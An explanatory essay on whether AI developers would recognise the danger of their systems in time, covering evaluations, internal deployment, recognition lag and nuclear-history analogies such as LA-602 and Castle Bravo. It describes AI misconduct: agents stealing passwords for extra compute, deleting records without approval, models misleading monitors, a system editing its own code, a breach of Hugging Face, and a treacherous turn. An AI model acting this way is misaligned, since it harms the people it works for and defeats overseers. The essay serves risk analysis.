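# Whether AI developers would recognise the danger of what they have built in time

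## What recognising the danger in time would require

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do most intellectual tasks at human level or above. Researchers have never agreed on a more exact definition. Founding figures of computing such as Alan Turing and Norbert Wiener already feared that people might lose control of very capable machines. A narrower worry is that the people who build AGI first may misjudge what their system can do, or what it would do given the chance, and learn the truth only when it is too late to prevent the harm.

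The people who would need to recognise the danger would most likely work at a frontier developer, one of the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Whether they would recognise it in time depends first on how they learn about their models.

### How developers find out what a model can do

In ordinary software, a programmer wrote the instructions behind every function. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives the example of a food delivery app, which lets customers tip the driver only because somebody programmed it to. He contrasts this with how his own company's AI models are made. A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights. A training program gives the model an example, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this over billions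 or trillions of examples. Nobody writes instructions for translating a sentence or finding a flaw in a piece of code. Amodei compares this to growing a plant, where the gardener chooses the species, the water and the trellis but cannot predict the exact shape.

In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes the company's large training runs as experiments and admits that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them. He has an interest in making OpenAI's products sound formidable, though admitting that the company does not understand them could also put buyers off. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, supports him by reporting that developers cannot always predict what behaviours will emerge when they train a new model, and that researchers often cannot trace how a given input leads to a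 given output.

Developers can, however, measure the progress of training quite precisely by checking how well the model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. The score is the average of −log *p* over the text, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so a lower score means better prediction. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026, gives OpenAI's internal figures. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 on OpenAI's main set of texts and GPT-4 about 0.91, while what OpenAI calls transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics appeared at scores below 0.8.

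If the logarithms are natural ones, as is usual, a score of 0.99 means that the model typically gave the right token a probability of 37 per cent, and a score of 0.76 means 47 per cent. No one could tell from that difference that the better predictor would solve open problems in mathematics. OpenAI learned this because its staff had been giving such problems to its models for over a year, and after an upgrade to a model at about 0.76, the answers began to arrive one after another in a single chat thread. Pachocki expects more abilities of this kind to appear at scores between 0.7 and 0.68. He does not know what they will be, and adds that "we may not be testing for them today" (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

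Developers learn about their models largely through evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. An ability that nobody thinks to test for can stay unknown until somebody discovers it by accident or the model uses it while working.

The stages of development follow a rough order, though they overlap. The developer collects and cleans data, then pre-trains the model on it for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, engineers refine the model with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. They alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification. They then add a harness, the software that gives a model tools, memory and repeated attempts, and evaluate the model for dangerous abilities. The developer next deploys the model internally,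 using it in its own work, and then releases it, either through a service it runs or by publishing the weights for anyone to download.

The danger can begin before release, because developers increasingly use their best models to write code and carry out AI research inside the company. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), these models often run with privileged access and in a different configuration from the public version. The same paper notes that once a product is on the market, users complain about it, outside researchers probe it, journalists write about it and competitors analyse it. Internal use produces no such signals, and outsiders learn what the company chooses to disclose. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) found that governance of internal deployment appeared to be absent. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026)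 found rules that touch on the subject but do not specify what developers must report about it.

A developer's internal models may be much more powerful than its public ones. For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, the Axios reporter Madison Mills (2026) spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They described unreleased models far more powerful than anything either company had sold, and a dispute over whether to keep future models internal permanently. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". For example, unreleased models carried out the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

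### Capability, disposition and exposure

A model's capabilities are what it can do when somebody uses it as well as possible, while its dispositions are what it tends to do in a given situation. Most locksmiths, for example, could burgle a house but never do. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023), a paper by researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, recommended that developers test for the two separately, with "dangerous capability evaluations" for what a model could do and "alignment evaluations" for its tendency to use those abilities harmfully.

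Danger also depends on exposure, meaning which files, networks, money, machines and people the system can reach. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* breaks this down into the importance of the systems an AI touches, the channels through which it can act, and the permissions people have given it. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and Ortega, 2025) likewise separates permissions from affordances, its term for the opportunities to affect the world that a system's surroundings offer. The distinction matters in practice because the surroundings can offer opportunities that nobody has given the system permission to use, such as a door left unlocked by mistake.

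An agent is an AI model with tools that carries out a task over many steps without a person directing each one. Suppose a company gives an agent the job of making its nightly backups run without errors. The agent can delete files, and when the disk is full, it deletes whatever takes up the most space without getting approval. On a test machine that holds only copies, this wastes someone's afternoon. Then an engineer moves the agent to the server with the only copy of the customers' records. The model's weights and behaviour haven't changed, and last week's tests would give the same results, but one full disk can now destroy the records for good. The move would have been harmless if the model had been unable to delete files or had tended to get approval first.

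A team can know exactly what its model can do and tends to do, and still miss the danger because a colleague in another department changed a setting that controls what the model can reach. A very capable model may also extend its own access. Pachocki writes in *An Alien Mind* that models are becoming superhuman at breaking into and out of computer systems. If he is right, a sufficiently capable agent can reach more than its permissions allow.

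### From a sign to a response

Getting from the first sign of a danger to an effective response involves five stages: signal, notice, interpretation, escalation and action. In a hypothetical example, a developer uses a new model internally to run research experiments. In some runs, the model copies passwords it comes across into its notes and later uses them to get more computing power than its task allowed.

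Recognising the danger requires a signal from which a person could in principle learn what is going on. That signal would be in the activity logs, and perhaps in the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers or acts. If the developer keeps no logs of its internal agents, or the model reasons without writing it down, there is nothing to find, and diligence at the later stages cannot make up for that. This stage may be getting harder. Pachocki reports that OpenAI can rely less and less on reading chains of thought, partly because newer models are much smarter even without written reasoning. Mills was also told that unreleased models write a misleading cover story for whoever monitors them, but her sources are anonymous and outsiders cannot check the claim.

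A person or a monitoring program then has to notice the trace. This step fails if, for example, the trace is one line among millions in a log and goes unnoticed until an investigator finds it after the accident.

An engineer who sees the line still has to interpret it, and there are many innocent explanations, such as a badly written task, a bug in the harness, or a quirk that the next round of training will remove. The mistake is easy to make because each of these explanations is sometimes true. An engineer who makes it closes a ticket that describes the event accurately but misclassifies it.

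If she concludes instead that the model takes access that nobody gave it, the finding has to reach someone with the authority to halt the experiments or withdraw the model. It may stop at a manager who has a deadline. It may also weaken as people pass it up, so that a report of stolen passwords reaches the top as an item about access settings under review.

Action is what that person then does, and it has to work. They can fail by deciding to wait until after the launch, or by acting promptly but ineffectively. For example, the security team might change every password, but the agent can still get in through a second account it has already made.

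The recognition lag is the time from the first available sign of a danger until someone able to stop the danger understands it. The lag begins when the sign is logged, even if nobody reads the entry. A company can therefore have a lag of three months and still truthfully report that it acted within an hour of learning about the problem. How long a lag is tolerable depends on how fast the danger develops.

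### What counts as too late

Recognition comes too late if the harm cannot be undone or if nobody can stop the system. Either condition can hold without the other. Anyone with the right password can switch off the backup agent, but the records are still gone. A system might also become impossible to stop before it has hurt anybody, for instance because copies are running on machines whose owners do not know about them.

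Specialists call the second condition loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reserves the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control where regaining it would be "either extremely costly or impossible". Because regaining control can be more or less costly, Stix and colleagues distinguish three degrees of loss of control. A government could in principle stop a program that had spread across the internet by shutting down a great many data centres, but it is much less certain that any government would do so in time.

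Experts disagree about how plausible such outcomes are. Using evidence published before December 2025, the report's contributors judged that the AI systems of the time lacked the necessary abilities, because agents lost track of long tasks and models could not reliably complete key steps in copying themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud servers. That assessment predates the incidents of 2026, and Pachocki's remark about breaking into and out of computer systems suggests that at least part of it is out of date.

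A developer's decision can become irreversible well before it causes harm, so the absence of damage so far is weak evidence that there is still time. For example, a developer that publishes a model's weights cannot recall them. If it turns out a year later that the model gives real help to people who want to make a pathogen, the last chance to withhold it was before the upload, when no one had yet been harmed.

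What counts as "too late" also depends on the harm in question. The company in the backup example has lost its records for good, but other companies that hear of it can take the delete command away from their own agents. A limited, survivable incident that shows a larger danger of the same kind is called a warning shot. The argument about AGI concerns harm so large that nobody would be able to learn from it afterwards.

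### Three failures that look alike afterwards

When something goes badly wrong, people tend to say that the builders did not know. This can describe quite different situations.

Perhaps no one in the company understood the danger, because there was no signal, no one noticed it, or the people who noticed it misread it. Better tests, fuller logs and better methods of looking inside models would help.

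It may also be that somebody understood the danger but the warning never reached the people who make the decisions, in which case another round of testing would have added little. Mills reports that employees of several frontier companies feel their executives have lost touch with the severity of the risks. It is hard to know how much weight to give this complaint, because some of the people at the top are publicly alarmed themselves. Pachocki, for example, has written that no laboratory has solved alignment (getting AI to act as people intend) and monitoring well enough to go on scaling at full speed for much longer. But an executive who is sincerely worried about AI in general may still not have heard about specific warning signs, such as the passwords.

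The remaining possibility is that engineers find the warning sign, interpret it correctly and tell the right person, but only after the point of no return. Faster reporting might help, as might deciding beforehand to go more slowly or to hold back irreversible steps.

After an accident, outsiders will often be unable to tell whether the developer had recognised the danger. Developers know what safety problems arose in training and how a model did on internal tests, but much of this information never leaves the company. A regulator who sees only the accident cannot tell whether an engineer had already warned of it in a memo.

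The employees who spoke to Mills also fear that executives will put profit ahead of safety. That would be a different kind of failure, because an executive could understand the danger in time and go ahead anyway. Better knowledge of the model would not change the outcome in that case.

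## The argument that the first builders may not understand their own system

The argument that a developer would recognise the danger too late has four premises:

1. Tests can understate what a new system can do.
2. Good behaviour in tests is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.
3. An organisation can hold a warning and not act on it.
4. The time available to respond may be shorter than the time needed.

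A developer might test whether a new model can break into a well-defended network, see it fail, and have nobody realise that it would have succeeded with better tools (premise 1). The developer might instead know about the ability, but the model might keep to its limits in every test and exceed them once it is working on the company's own servers (premise 2). Or an engineer might report that the model has exceeded its limits, and the report might sit in a queue (premise 3).

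None of these mistakes has to be disastrous if there is plenty of time. The developer finds out when the model surprises somebody, then withdraws and repairs it, which is how engineers in most fields learn. But a shortage of time isn't enough to cause a disaster, because if the tests were accurate and the managers acted on them, the developer would know about the danger before the model could do harm. The argument therefore needs premise 4 and at least one of the other three. To defeat it, a critic can show either that there would be enough time or that the tests, the model's good behaviour and the organisation are all reliable. The best-known critics concentrate on the first, which is less work to show.

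The premises are hard to deny because they are only about what can or may happen. People disagree about how likely these things are for a system that could do irreversible harm. The probabilities may also be linked, since a very capable model could be both harder to test and faster to act. If there is a 50 per cent chance of a serious misjudgement and a 20 per cent chance of too little time, the chance of both is 10 per cent if the two are independent, but it could be as high as 20 per cent if they tend to occur together.

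The argument concerns the first builders because a company that builds the second such system can study what happened to the first.

### How the argument developed

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version of this argument in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in a 2008 book on global catastrophes. His draft of the chapter (Yudkowsky, 2006) opens with the claim that by far the greatest danger of AI is that "people conclude too early that they understand it". He thought this problem also occurred in other fields, such as physics, but was unusually acute in AI. He opened a later chapter, *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, with the same sentence.

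The 2008 chapter also contains a version of premise 4. Yudkowsky argues that an AI might become more intelligent extremely fast, most obviously by improving its own design, which would leave its builders little time to correct a mistake. His argument applies even to well-meaning builders. In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks*, his other chapter in the same book, he points out that hardly anyone would prefer to destroy the world, so people who did it would probably be "quite taken aback".

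Yudkowsky was writing about human overconfidence, before there were general-purpose models to test. People often overrate their understanding of AI, but this doesn't show that engineers with full access to a model and its logs would do the same. They might if, as the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested in *Superintelligence* (2014), a system could behave well while it was weak and stop once it was strong enough to get its way. Bostrom called this the treacherous turn. A run of good test results could then make the builders more confident even though they were no safer.

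In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Lemoine Effect*, part of its online supplement, deals with premise 3. It is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who was ridiculed for claiming that the LaMDA model was sentient. Yudkowsky and Soares think that the most easily alarmed person raises each alarm about AI too early, and that others correctly dismiss it. When the technology improves and the alarm becomes justified, it is hard to raise again because everyone remembers it as foolish. They list cases that they think already fit this pattern, such as a Sakana AI system that tried to edit its own code to get more time for a task. They accept that these systems were weak, and that nobody knows whether the models were really scheming or just acting out the role of a rogue AI.

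This plausibly explains how engineers could see a sign and misread it, but it does not hold in every case. Years of premature alarms did not stop OpenAI and other AI companies' executives from taking later ones seriously. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports that by late September 2026, OpenAI had abandoned the planned rollout of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, and AI executives were jointly calling for a slowdown.

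### Whether the builders would know that they had built AGI

Developers might also build AGI without realising it, since there is no agreed test for it. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, said that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, and perhaps to that model. He later left open which model marked the start of the AGI era, writing that it was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one", as Business Today reported in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026).

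Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, was more definite and declared that AGI had arrived. He had an obvious interest in saying so. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that his post mentioned that OpenAI had trained Astra on 100,000 Grace Blackwell chips, which Nvidia makes. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the industry, objected that Huang had given neither evidence nor a definition. Astra met only one or two of the requirements in Marcus's own ten-point definition. According to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026), he also argued that good results on particular benchmarks do not show that a system has general capabilities. The consultancy Forrester complained in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent* that Marcus had helped to write an earlier definition and then moved to a harder one, with several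 requirements that look more like superintelligence.

OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". According to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, the company did not formally claim in its launch materials that Astra was AGI. Astra's test results were mixed. It scored 41.4 per cent on a test of automating multi-step office workflows, and its score of 61 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's general index was the same as its predecessor's. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a model into an unfamiliar game without instructions, it scored 99.9 per cent and usually needed fewer moves than people did. For that result, it used software that let it keep its reasoning from one move to the next. It scored 62.7 per cent on the standard version of the test, which erases this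 reasoning after every move. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

OpenAI recognised that Astra was dangerous without having to settle any of this. Business Standard reports that the company classed Astra as its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold in its safety framework, which means it can find unknown security flaws and use them to attack well-defended systems largely by itself. OpenAI restricted the most dangerous capabilities to a small group of vetted users.

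The dispute over Astra is therefore weak evidence that developers overlook dangers, but it does suggest that "AGI" would be a bad trigger for precautions. A company that promised to stop and take stock once it had built AGI could build it and carry on, sincerely believing that it hadn't. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton computer scientists, reject most of the argument about the first builders, but they agree in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that people won't necessarily know whether AGI exists even after somebody has built it, partly because the concept is so imprecise.

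### The case that developers would recognise the danger

The company that trained a new model knows more about it than anyone else. Its staff have the weights, the training records and the full chains of thought, and they can repeat a test with any tools they like. They often use the model in their own work before outsiders see it. They are therefore likely to be the first people able to find any sign of danger.

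Developers also have good reasons to look for danger. An agent that ignores its instructions is a poor product, and a serious accident could ruin the company. Yudkowsky's remark that hardly anyone wants to destroy the world also supports this side, because people who don't want to cause a catastrophe have reason to check whether they are about to. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor say they believe safety is part of the reason that Waymo, which was cautious, leads the self-driving car industry, while Uber had to sell its self-driving unit and Cruise fell behind after losing its licence. But they also discuss social media, where it is hard to trace a harm to a particular product and the market has done much less to make companies careful. The incentive is weaker still if the first accident is so bad that no company survives to learn from it.

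Developers have also warned too early. In early 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote fairly convincing text, but published only the smallest of its four versions, with 124 million parameters. It feared that people would misuse the larger ones, as VentureBeat explained in *OpenAI releases curtailed version of GPT-2 language model*. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) describes how OpenAI released them in stages so that it could study the risks between releases. In its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* (2019), OpenAI still said that malicious use of the third version could change its plans for the largest.

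The largest version, with 1.5 billion parameters, came out that November. OpenAI's *GPT-2 1.5B release* reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of the model's text out of 10. The largest version scored 6.91 and the one before it 6.72, so OpenAI concluded that releasing it would add little risk. A partner institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to produce propaganda. OpenAI had not found anyone doing so, but said it could not be aware of all threats.

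OpenAI's delay in releasing GPT-2 is evidence that a developer can look for trouble and hold a model back before anyone gets hurt. It is weaker evidence that developers understand their models. If GPT-2 was never very dangerous, OpenAI misjudged it, though on the side of caution. The lack of misuse could also mean that the delay worked. Holding a model back guards against misuse by the public, but it does much less to guard against an agent working inside the company.

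### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor's main argument does not require developers to understand their models well. They admit that testing misses failures that look obvious afterwards. Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, behaved erratically in long conversations, apparently because its developers had not expected anyone to talk to it for more than a few turns. A tool from the health software company Epic for predicting sepsis did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so in testing it could rely on the doctor's diagnosis.

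They reject premise 4. In their view, AI causes harm mainly when people deploy it, and organisations adopt new technology slowly where mistakes have serious consequences, often over decades. People trust a system with important decisions only after it has performed well on less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it ignores traffic laws or tries to steal the paperclips, its owners shut it down and its makers redesign it, long before it runs anything important.

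A system might pretend to be reliable until it had more power. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to catch it lying. They can also limit its access, monitor it, and install circuit breakers that stop it automatically when it crosses a safety threshold. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor add that controlling AI without first aligning it does not seem particularly hard.

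The robot is a convenient example because it is too simple to hide its flaw. Good conduct in small jobs justifies trust in large ones only if the system behaves the same way in both, and anyone who accepts premise 2 will doubt that it does. Developers can also skip gradual adoption by giving a new model privileged access to their own computers as soon as training ends. The unreleased models that breached Hugging Face had not first been tested through years of use in hospitals or banks.

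Narayanan and Kapoor themselves limit the point about slow adoption in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson. They note that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organisations to adopt AI. The same is true of an agent that breaks into other people's computers on its own initiative, so their case depends mostly on the other defences.

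Narayanan and Kapoor report that Thompson (2026), in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, thinks AI is abnormal partly because even the people who develop it do not know its risks. Their reply does not depend on developers knowing the risks. They do not expect the AI transition to be smooth by default, and they want governments to spread defences across society so that safety does not rely on a few companies. For example, governments could help hospitals and power companies find their own security flaws, and could screen orders for synthetic DNA. If such defences worked, a developer's mistake would do less damage and there would be more time to correct it. But many of these defences do not exist yet, and Narayanan and Kapoor say the United States government has done little to build them.

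The AI Futures Project, a group that expects much faster change, disputes several of their claims in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, including the claim that control without alignment is sufficient. It also objects to their calling catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, by which they mean one that further research might show to be zero. In November 2025, the two camps set out some points of agreement in a joint statement, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. According to its abstract, both camps expect AI to behave mostly like a normal technology until strong AGI emerges, if it ever does. They still disagree about what would happen then, which is the subject of the argument about the first builders.

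### A chain of steps or a set of detectors

Suppose that recognising a danger takes three steps: noticing it, interpreting it and escalating it. If each step fails 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the probability that all three succeed is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512, so recognition fails about 49 per cent of the time.

Now suppose that the developer has three independent detectors, such as a test before release, a program that monitors the logs and an outside evaluator, and that any one of them is enough to raise the alarm. If each misses 20 per cent of dangers, the probability that all three miss is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8 per cent. The 20 per cent figure is invented, but it is the same one used for the chain, which would fail about half the time. The layered defences that Narayanan and Kapoor describe are closer to the detectors, while premise 3 makes sense only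 if there is a chain.

Both results also assume that the failures are independent. Suppose instead that half of each step's or detector's failures have a common cause. Then 10 per cent of the time, this cause makes all the steps or detectors fail at once. The rest of the time, each fails independently with a probability of about 11 per cent, which keeps its overall failure rate at 20 per cent.

| How far the failures coincide | The three-step chain fails | All three detectors miss |
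|---|---|---|
| Independent | 49% | 0.8% |
| Half have a common cause | 37% | 10% |
| All have a common cause | 20% | 20% |

When failures share a cause, a chain becomes somewhat more reliable, but a set of detectors loses much of the benefit of having more than one. Anyone who relies on several detectors therefore has to show that they fail for different reasons. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test would pass both the developer's evaluation and the outsider's. A monitoring program built on the same model might share its blind spots. Narayanan and Kapoor warn of a similar risk when many products rely on one model, and compare it to the computer worms that spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s.

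In practice, a developer relies on both detectors and a chain of steps, because someone has to interpret an alarm and pass it on. If there are three independent detectors, and each detector and each of those two steps fails 20 per cent of the time, recognition fails in 36.5 per cent of cases. Adding a fourth detector would only reduce this to 36.1 per cent. Halving the rate of failure in passing on the warning would instead reduce it to 28.6 per cent, so a company that already tests its models well may gain more from improving how it handles warnings than from adding another detector.

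Optimists can answer that developers will get more than one chance to recognise the danger. If weaker systems cause five incidents first, and the three-step chain applies to each independently, the probability that the developer misses the danger every time is 0.488 to the fifth power, or about 2.8 per cent. Yudkowsky and Soares would say that the incidents are not independent, because people who have dismissed the first will dismiss the next four for the same reason. All five incidents would also have to happen before the dangerous system exists.

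## Scientists who misjudged the power of what they were building

The argument's first premise, put more generally, is that people who build something new can be badly wrong about what it will do. The history of nuclear physics is a good place to check this because the scientists were among the best of their time and knew that a mistake could be terrible. Their memoirs, patents and once-secret reports record what they believed before they knew the answer.

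### Rutherford, Fermi and Szilard

In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, then the world's leading nuclear physicist, told a meeting of the British Association for the Advancement of Science that people who expected useful power from the atom were talking moonshine. How wrong he was depends on which account of the speech is accurate. *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), a report in *Nature*, calls such expectations "the merest moonshine". *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) quotes a more careful version, limited to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. Rutherford's biographer A. S. Eve printed a bolder one, in which Rutherford doubted that physicists would ever control atomic energy well enough to make it commercially valuable.

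Rutherford had a good reason for his view. The year before, his colleagues John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton had built a machine that fired protons at lithium and split some of its nuclei. Each split released a lot of energy, but so few protons hit a nucleus that the machine used far more energy than it produced. Rutherford was right that this method would not supply power, but he overlooked the chain reaction, in which a nucleus split by a neutron gives off two or more neutrons that can split others, so no machine has to keep firing particles. If every split causes two more, eighty rounds are enough to split about half a kilogram of uranium. Rutherford already knew of the neutron, which James Chadwick had discovered in his laboratory in 1932, and he told the same meeting that it would be a powerful tool for research.

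Leo Szilard, a physicist who had left Germany that spring, read about the speech in the London newspapers. Szilard (1968) recalls in *Reminiscences* that he was still thinking about it when the idea of a chain reaction came to him as he crossed a street. In 1934 he applied for a patent that described how such a reaction would behave, including the critical mass, the smallest amount of material that can keep it going. He had read a novel by H. G. Wells about atomic bombs, so he assigned the patent to the British Admiralty to keep it secret.

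But Szilard did not know which element could sustain a chain reaction. He first suspected beryllium, which looked unstable only because the published figure for the mass of helium was wrong. The physicists he spoke to were unenthusiastic. In December 1938 he gave up and wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, because he could not make the process work. A few weeks later he heard that Otto Hahn, a chemist in Berlin, had split uranium.

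Leo Szilard wanted physicists to keep their results from the Germans, and asked Isidor Rabi of Columbia University to raise the matter with Enrico Fermi, the most eminent nuclear physicist in New York. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, recounts that Fermi answered "Nuts!" and said he thought a chain reaction was a remote possibility, perhaps 10 per cent. Rabi replied that 10 per cent was not remote if it meant they might die of it.

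One outcome cannot show that Fermi's estimate of a 10 per cent chance of a chain reaction was bad, because events with that probability do sometimes happen. He and Szilard disagreed mainly about what to do in the meantime. Both wanted to be conservative, which Fermi thought meant playing the possibility down and Szilard thought meant assuming the worst and preparing for it.

The argument did not last long. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn showed in a one-afternoon experiment that uranium gives off neutrons when it splits. Fermi found the same in his own experiment. That summer Fermi, Szilard and Herbert Anderson overestimated uranium instead, concluding that it would sustain a chain reaction in ordinary water, until a visiting physicist, George Placzek, explained why it would not. These errors lasted weeks or months and hurt nobody, because the physicists could test their ideas on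 a small scale and had colleagues who argued with them. An AI developer that tests a model in a sealed environment hopes to find its mistakes in the same way.

### Whether a bomb could set fire to the atmosphere

Physicists imagined a runaway atomic explosion long before anyone could cause one. Badash et al. recount that in 1903 Rutherford playfully suggested to a colleague that the right detonator might send a wave of disintegration through all matter and turn the Earth into helium. He later assured a friend that there was nothing to fear, because the Earth was so old that anything of the kind would already have happened.

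The question became practical during the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reports that the physicist Edward Teller's calculations suggested the heat of a bomb might start runaway fusion in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide fast enough can react and release energy. If a patch of hot air produced energy faster than it lost it, the surrounding air would heat up and react too, and the reaction could spread around the world.

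In 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the calculation in a secret report, LA-602. They compared how fast the hot air would gain energy with how fast it would lose it. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the three deliberately overestimated the danger. Their worst-case assumptions were that nuclei reacted at every direct hit and that each reaction released 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).

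Hot nuclei lose energy to the electrons around them, which give off radiation as they swerve past nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes. Konopinski and his colleagues found that these energy losses were greater than the gains at every temperature they considered, so the fire would go out.

The safety margin narrowed as the air got hotter. The ratio of energy losses to gains was only about 1.6 just above a temperature of 10 MeV, which is more than a hundred billion degrees. But only a bomb far bigger than any the laboratory was considering could heat enough air to that temperature. In such a large volume, the radiation would also collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off even more of their energy.

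Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the summary of LA-602, in which the physicists concluded that no self-propagating chain of reactions was "likely to be started". They left open a distant chance that some more complicated kind of burning could sustain itself, and called for more work because their argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Hans Bethe, who had led the Manhattan Project's theoretical division, was much less guarded in a 1991 interview, recalling that Konopinski had shown igniting the atmosphere to be "incredibly impossible".

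LA-602 is a good example for people who trust builders to recognise danger. The physicists considered a catastrophe that had never happened, made assumptions that overstated the risk, and correctly concluded that a nuclear bomb would not ignite the atmosphere. But the report appeared a year after the first bomb test, which weakens the example. Earlier calculations had reassured the project's leaders, but not completely. James Conant, one of the senior officials at the test, saw a flash much longer and brighter than he had expected and briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

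### Castle Bravo

Eight years after LA-602, scientists from the same laboratory got an important nuclear calculation wrong. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands, in a test code-named Castle Bravo. The bomb contained a new solid fuel, lithium deuteride, a compound of lithium and deuterium (a heavy form of hydrogen). Deuterium fuses most easily with tritium, an even heavier form, which is radioactive and hard to store, so the scientists designed the bomb to make its own tritium from the lithium as it exploded.

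Natural lithium has two forms, lithium-6 and lithium-7. According to Brookings' *Castle Bravo*, 40 per cent of the lithium in the fuel was lithium-6. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers treated as inert. The explosion went like this:

1. A fission bomb inside the device compressed and heated the fuel and flooded it with neutrons.
2. Neutrons hit lithium-6 nuclei and split them into helium and tritium, as the designers had planned.
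3. The tritium fused with deuterium. This released energy and a very fast neutron each time.
4. Some of these fast neutrons hit lithium-7 nuclei and broke them into helium, tritium and another neutron. A slow neutron has too little energy to do this.
5. The extra tritium fused as well, and the extra neutrons caused still more reactions, including fission in the uranium around the fuel.

Accounts differ on the yield the designers expected. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* gives a prediction of 6 to 7 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT), while *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives 4 to 8. The bomb yielded 15 megatons, nearly twice the highest prediction. Ord and his co-authors class this as the failure of a model, because the designers understood the relevant theory but left out a reaction that supplied most of the energy.

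*Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013), a history for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, calls the Bravo test the only American nuclear test that caused prompt harm to civilians. Fallout reached inhabited islands within hours, overexposed about 665 residents to radiation and forced the emergency evacuation of three atolls. It also irradiated American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. The yield was not the only cause, and the history also discusses a shift in the winds.

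Earlier planners had been more careful than those of Castle Bravo in 1954. For the 1946 tests at Bikini, the Navy moved the people of nearby Rongelap away because nobody knew how far the contamination would spread. They were still at home for Castle Bravo, although the bomb was hundreds of times as powerful. In 1952, before the first full test of a hydrogen bomb, Ivy Mike, scientists expected a yield of 10 megatons but allowed for a small chance of 50. The task force removed all its staff from the test atoll and took the people of the nearest inhabited atoll aboard a ship. Its scientific leaders even called a meeting to discuss whether the explosion could cause a tsunami. If the planners of Castle Bravo had also allowed for five times the expected yield, they would have been prepared for the 15 megatons it produced.

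Castle Bravo's designers may have felt more confident because the yield of the earlier Mike test was close to the design figure. But Mike burned liquid deuterium, so its success was no evidence about how lithium-7 would behave. An AI developer is in a similar position if it forecasts one generation of models accurately and then trains the next in a new way.

Before Challenger and Chernobyl, people had warnings that their organisations failed to act on, but the designers of Castle Bravo seem to have had none. A laboratory experiment could in principle have shown them how lithium-7 reacts with fast neutrons, but they thought the material would do nothing, so they had no reason to look at it closely.

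### The chance that a safety argument is wrong

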